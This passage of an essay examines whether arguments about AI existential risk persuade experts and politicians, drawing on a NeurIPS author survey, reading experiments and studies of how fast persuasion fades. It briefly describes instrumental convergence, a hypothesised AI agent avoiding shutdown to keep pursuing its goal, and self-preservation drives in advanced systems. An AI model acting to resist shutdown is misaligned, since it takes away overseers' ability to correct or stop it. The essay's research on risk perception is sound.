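A politician who doubts a campaigner's explanation may ask an AI expert to check it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many experts would be hearing parts of it for the first time. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds were academics. He asked how well they knew four ideas from research on AI safety:

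| Idea | Meaning | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control systems that are more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as their own survival | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% |

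The fourth step in García Martínez's explanation is instrumental convergence, in which an agent avoids shutdown because it could not reach its goal if it were shut down. Among the academics, 70% had at most heard of the term. Some probably knew the idea by another name, since 51% of all respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

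Many respondents had objections before reading anything: 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, 42% that AGI is too far away to worry about, 37% that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Yet 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least a fifth must therefore have held the compatible views that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

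Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. It is just as plausible that people who already worry about AI read more about it because they are worried. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from an AI risk fellowship that he took part in. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

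Field then tried to change the respondents' minds by randomly assigning each of them one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but their concern rose only slightly, and no text clearly changed their views more than the others. One respondent complained that the reading extrapolated from a graph, and said the same logic would predict transistors smaller than physics allows.

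Field thinks experts hold settled worldviews that a short text can't change. He may be right, and eight of the ten self-described experts at Harvard did not change their views either. But only 87 people reached the last part of his survey, or about 22 for each text, so he could have detected only a large difference.

### Months later

Kestin and Soares, Field, and Hoes and Gilardi do not report surveying people again weeks later, but an older experiment included a follow-up survey. In 2016 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used the last digit of his readers' birth dates to assign them one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay about whether we live in a simulation. According to his *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the AI risk essays raised concern by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and two thirds of that increase remained after a month. Readers who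 knew little about the subject changed their views only slightly more than the rest.

The participants were fans of the blog, who may have wanted to please its author. About a third did not return for the second survey. One commenter asked whether people who disliked the subject had dropped out, which could have made the effect look more durable than it was.

A much larger study found far more fading over a longer period. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader, for a median of 14 minutes. The topics did not include AI risk. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and who prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about something neutral,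 the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points and untrained people shifted them by 4.7.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

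If the Harvard shift of 6.4 points faded at the same rate as the blog readers' shift, about four points would have been left in April. If it faded at the same rate as the human persuaders' effect, only 0.3 points would be left by the end of the year. These figures are only illustrations, since a talk about extinction may be more memorable than a conversation about public policy. They still support Orpheus's view that staffers need to hear an idea more than once. They also suggest that the effect of ControlAI's briefings may have faded, since it seems to have had only one full conversation with most of the parliamentarians it briefed.

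### What is different for a politician

At Harvard, nobody had to defend their answer to voters, journalists or colleagues, as a politician would. A politician who has signed a public statement would also find it awkward to back out. A signature could therefore help a belief last, or it could keep the politician's position in place after the belief has faded, and we can't tell which from the number of signatures.

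Having to defend a claim in public may also make politicians more careful listeners. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people were hardly any more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of the persuader's claims were false. But opponents will soon challenge a minister who repeats a false claim in Parliament.

A politician's party probably affects what they do about AI risk more than whether they believe in it. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. State legislators in both American parties were also worried about AI, but disagreed about regulation. Any Republican convinced by Hinton's briefing in September 2026 still belonged to a party whose president had called such warnings a hoax.

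Politicians also hear from people who want them to reach the opposite conclusion. In 2024, for example, lobbyists told members of Congress that safety rules would protect the largest companies. The first round of the AI Impacts poll hints at how much this matters. In that round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In later rounds the researchers removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. The first-round result is fragile because only 40 people took part.

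The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them. An adviser can do the same by raising and answering the best objections during the briefing. She won't be there the following week, when a lobbyist argues against regulation and the politician has to remember her answers.
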